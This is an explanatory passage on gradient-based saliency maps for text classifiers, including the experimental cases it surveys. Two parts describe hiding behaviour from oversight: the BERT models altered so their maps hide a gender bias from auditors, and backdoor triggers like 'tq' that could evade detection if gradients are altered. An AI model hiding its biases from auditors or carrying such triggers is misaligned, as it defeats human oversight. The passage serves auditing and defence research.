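Bilodeau and colleagues proved that models with misleading scores exist. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues had already built some in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), altering BERT classifiers so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant words. The altered models still gave the same label as the originals to 99% of texts in a sentiment task and 98% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

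In the original sentiment classifier, the first word of the text had the highest score in 8% of maps based on the size of gradient times input. After the alteration, it had the highest score in more than 99%. The alteration distorted SmoothGrad maps almost as much. For integrated gradients, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, although a stronger version of the alteration raised it to 48%.

A function of one variable shows how this is possible:

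$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The output $f(x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the input a score of $f(x) - f(0)$, which stays within 0.01 of $x$ because the swings cancel along the path. With many inputs, this cancellation keeps only the total of the scores accurate, so individual scores can still be wrong.

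Wang and colleagues also hid a real bias. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians in biographies, using data in which gender strongly predicted the answer, then altered it so that its maps no longer revealed the bias. An auditor who relied on maps would miss it. Changing "she" to "he" and rerunning the classifier would still expose the bias, because the alteration barely changed the predictions. Deliberate tampering is less of a concern for a developer who trained the classifier, but anyone auditing a model supplied by someone else should test its behaviour as well as its gradients.

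### How people read highlights

Even a correct map can mislead if people misread its colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with the words shaded in different strengths of red. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves had to come from how people read the display.

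Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also increased with word length, up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words have larger coloured boxes. They were higher for strongly positive or negative words, lower for words in long sentences, and rose during the session. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why it would be important.

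Readers of a dialogue map are likely to discount separators and punctuation in the same way. But they can't tell from the colour whether the bright full stop is only an attention sink or a position where the model gathered information about the complaint, in which case they would be wrong to discount it.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then in English with real integrated gradients scores instead of random ones. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while several other effects appeared in only one or two. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again with SHAP scores and text from Wikipedia, and reported that the words next to a highlighted word also affect how people rate it.

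Changing the display can reduce some of these biases. When Schuff and colleagues used bar charts instead of shading, the effect of word length disappeared. Adjusting the colours to counteract predicted misreadings reduced the drift over the session. Bar charts are probably better for dialogue, where some of the highest scores may belong to a comma or a full stop.

### Finding errors with a map

People can also use a map to decide where to experiment. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a tool for this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They had trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and they paid contractors to find injuries it missed. The contractors had to rewrite a passage until the classifier scored it below 5%, while keeping the injury in the story.

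The tool highlighted in yellow the tokens with the largest gradient norms. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the classifier's score. The contractors could also insert words or rewrite the text freely. The table gives the average time to find one error, before and after Ziegler and colleagues retrained the classifier on errors contractors had found earlier.

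| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 35% |
| Retrained | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 41% |

In an earlier informal trial with one contractor, the tool made about a tenfold difference. The larger experiment's estimate is more believable, and saving a third or more of the time is still useful.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledges that the team never tested the highlighting separately from the other features, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the gradients. The list of replacements may well have helped more, since it ranked specific word swaps by their effect on the score, while a gradient norm only suggests where a swap might matter.

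Redwood Research later called the tone of its first announcement "too positive", because retraining had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled stories. It still considered the tools strong, and one example supports that view. A team member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to construct a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. This is a rare documented case of token saliency helping people discover something new about a model, although the saliency map was only part of the tool.

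#### Patterns across many maps

One map can't show whether a classifier relies on a word regularly or only in one text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* therefore grouped thousands of maps by their highest-scoring tokens. It represented each text as a list with one entry for each token in BERT's vocabulary, entered the gradient norms of the text's five highest-scoring tokens, set all other entries to zero, and clustered the lists.

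Among 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative, one cluster had the top terms "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Its reviews contained ratings such as "3/10", which indicate the correct label. At least 12% of reviews in the data set had such a rating. The cluster was 98% pure but contained only half of the sampled reviews with ratings, so the method was better at revealing the pattern than at finding every instance. In a data set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the method found a group of automatically generated comments that all began with "redirect talk:" and were labelled harmless.

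The paper then checked its findings by editing comments. It took the ten terms with the highest average scores in toxic comments and inserted them, one at a time, into harmless ones. The probability of "toxic" rose by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 31 for terms chosen by how strongly they were associated with the label. Masking the high-scoring terms in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34 points, compared with 22 for the terms chosen by association. The maps therefore provided information about the classifier that word statistics could not.

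The same approach could show that an escalation classifier relies on a stock phrase such as "I'm transferring you to my supervisor", which agents write after the decision to escalate. It would miss rules that depend on word order or a token's position, because the lists don't record either. This is a serious limitation for dialogue, where the same word can imply different things depending on whether the customer or the agent uses it.

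The paper also lists the five highest-scoring tokens for each of 12 toxicity comments. A word or part of a word ranks first in all 12, and [CLS] or [SEP] is also in the top five in nine of them. These are selected examples, many of them very short, but they suggest that special tokens can score high in a fine-tuned BERT without outranking the decisive word. The paper's lists of top terms for its review clusters exclude special tokens and punctuation, so they can't show how common this is.

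#### Planted triggers

An attacker can train a model to give a chosen label whenever a text contains a trigger, such as the meaningless word "tq". This is called a backdoor. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, detect triggers by looking for tokens that have both unusually high attention and an unusually large gradient. If $A_k$ is the total attention that token $k$ receives, averaged over all heads and layers, and $G_k$ is its gradient norm, the score is

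$$(A_k - \bar{A}) \times \frac{G_k}{\bar{G}}$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{G}$ are the averages over the tokens in the text. Because each token's attention weights add up to 1, $\bar{A}$ is always 1. A trigger with an attention total of 4 and a gradient five times the average scores $3 \times 5 = 15$. A separator with an attention total of 8 but half the average gradient scores $7 \times 0.5 = 3.5$. Combining the two measures can therefore keep an ordinary attention sink from looking like a trigger.

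If a text's highest score is above a threshold, the method changes one or two characters in the suspicious token and classifies the text again. For BERT, the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores on clean texts, so about one clean text in 20 would be flagged. In all nine combinations of three attacks and three data sets, the attack's success rate fell to zero, and BERT still classified 91% to 95% of clean texts correctly.

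Another model, ALBERT, was harder to protect. Das and colleagues lowered its threshold to the 65th percentile, which flags about a third of clean texts. One attack on short film reviews still succeeded 20% of the time, and accuracy on clean reviews was only 82%.

Rare trigger words are an easy case for gradients, like the planted tokens in the shortcut experiments. A writing style used as a trigger might not make any single token stand out. An attacker who knew about the defence could also try to alter the gradients, as Wang and colleagues did.

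### Following up the map of the refund conversation

In the refund conversation, the map was brightest at "never" and the last [SEP]. A developer can use this to form a hypothesis, such as that the classifier escalates because the customer reports a missing refund. A simpler hypothesis is that the classifier reacts to the word "never". The developer can then test between them by rewriting the customer's turn so that the two hypotheses predict different labels.

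| Customer's turn | If the missing refund matters | If the word "never" matters |
|---|---|---|
| The refund never came. | Escalate | Escalate |
| My money still hasn't arrived. | Escalate | Don't escalate |
| There was never a problem. | Don't escalate | Escalate |

It helps to write down the expected result before running each edit. Under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a faithful explanation must predict the effect of a change to within a stated margin. Suppose the gradient predicts that replacing "never" with "finally" will lower the logit difference by 0.5, but the difference falls from 3 to −1. The map identified a word that matters but greatly underestimated the effect of this swap.

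Next, the developer can swap the speaker labels without changing the words, so that the agent reports the missing refund and the customer apologises. If the logit difference hardly changes, the classifier is probably ignoring who said what, even if "Customer" is bright on the map. A large change is harder to interpret. Customers rarely promise to deliver refunds, so the classifier may be reacting to an odd conversation rather than to who said what. Testing a more natural version, in which the agent writes "I see the refund never came", would help to distinguish the two.

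The developer also needs to compare the effect of changing "never" with the effect of changing other words. They could make 50 copies of the conversation and replace one randomly chosen word in each with another plausible word, keeping the separators and speaker labels fixed. If only one of the 50 changes moves the logit difference by 4 or more, "never" is unusually important. If 20 of them do, the classifier is unstable on this conversation, and the map has not identified an unusually important word.

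The developer can repeat the earlier patching test for the last [SEP] at every layer, copying its hidden state from the "never" version into the "finally" version. With 12 layers to patch, the whole procedure takes about 70 runs. Even at 70 milliseconds per run, which is slow for a small classifier, that takes about five seconds.

Before hiding [CLS], the [SEP] tokens, the speaker labels or the punctuation, the developer should also record each one's share of the total gradient norm. These shares are most useful when compared with averages over a few hundred other conversations. Suppose the last [SEP] has 30% of the norm in this conversation. If its average is 29%, its brightness reflects how the classifier treats conversations in general. If its average is 8%, something about this conversation has made the classifier unusually sensitive to that token, and the developer should pay more attention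 to the patching test.
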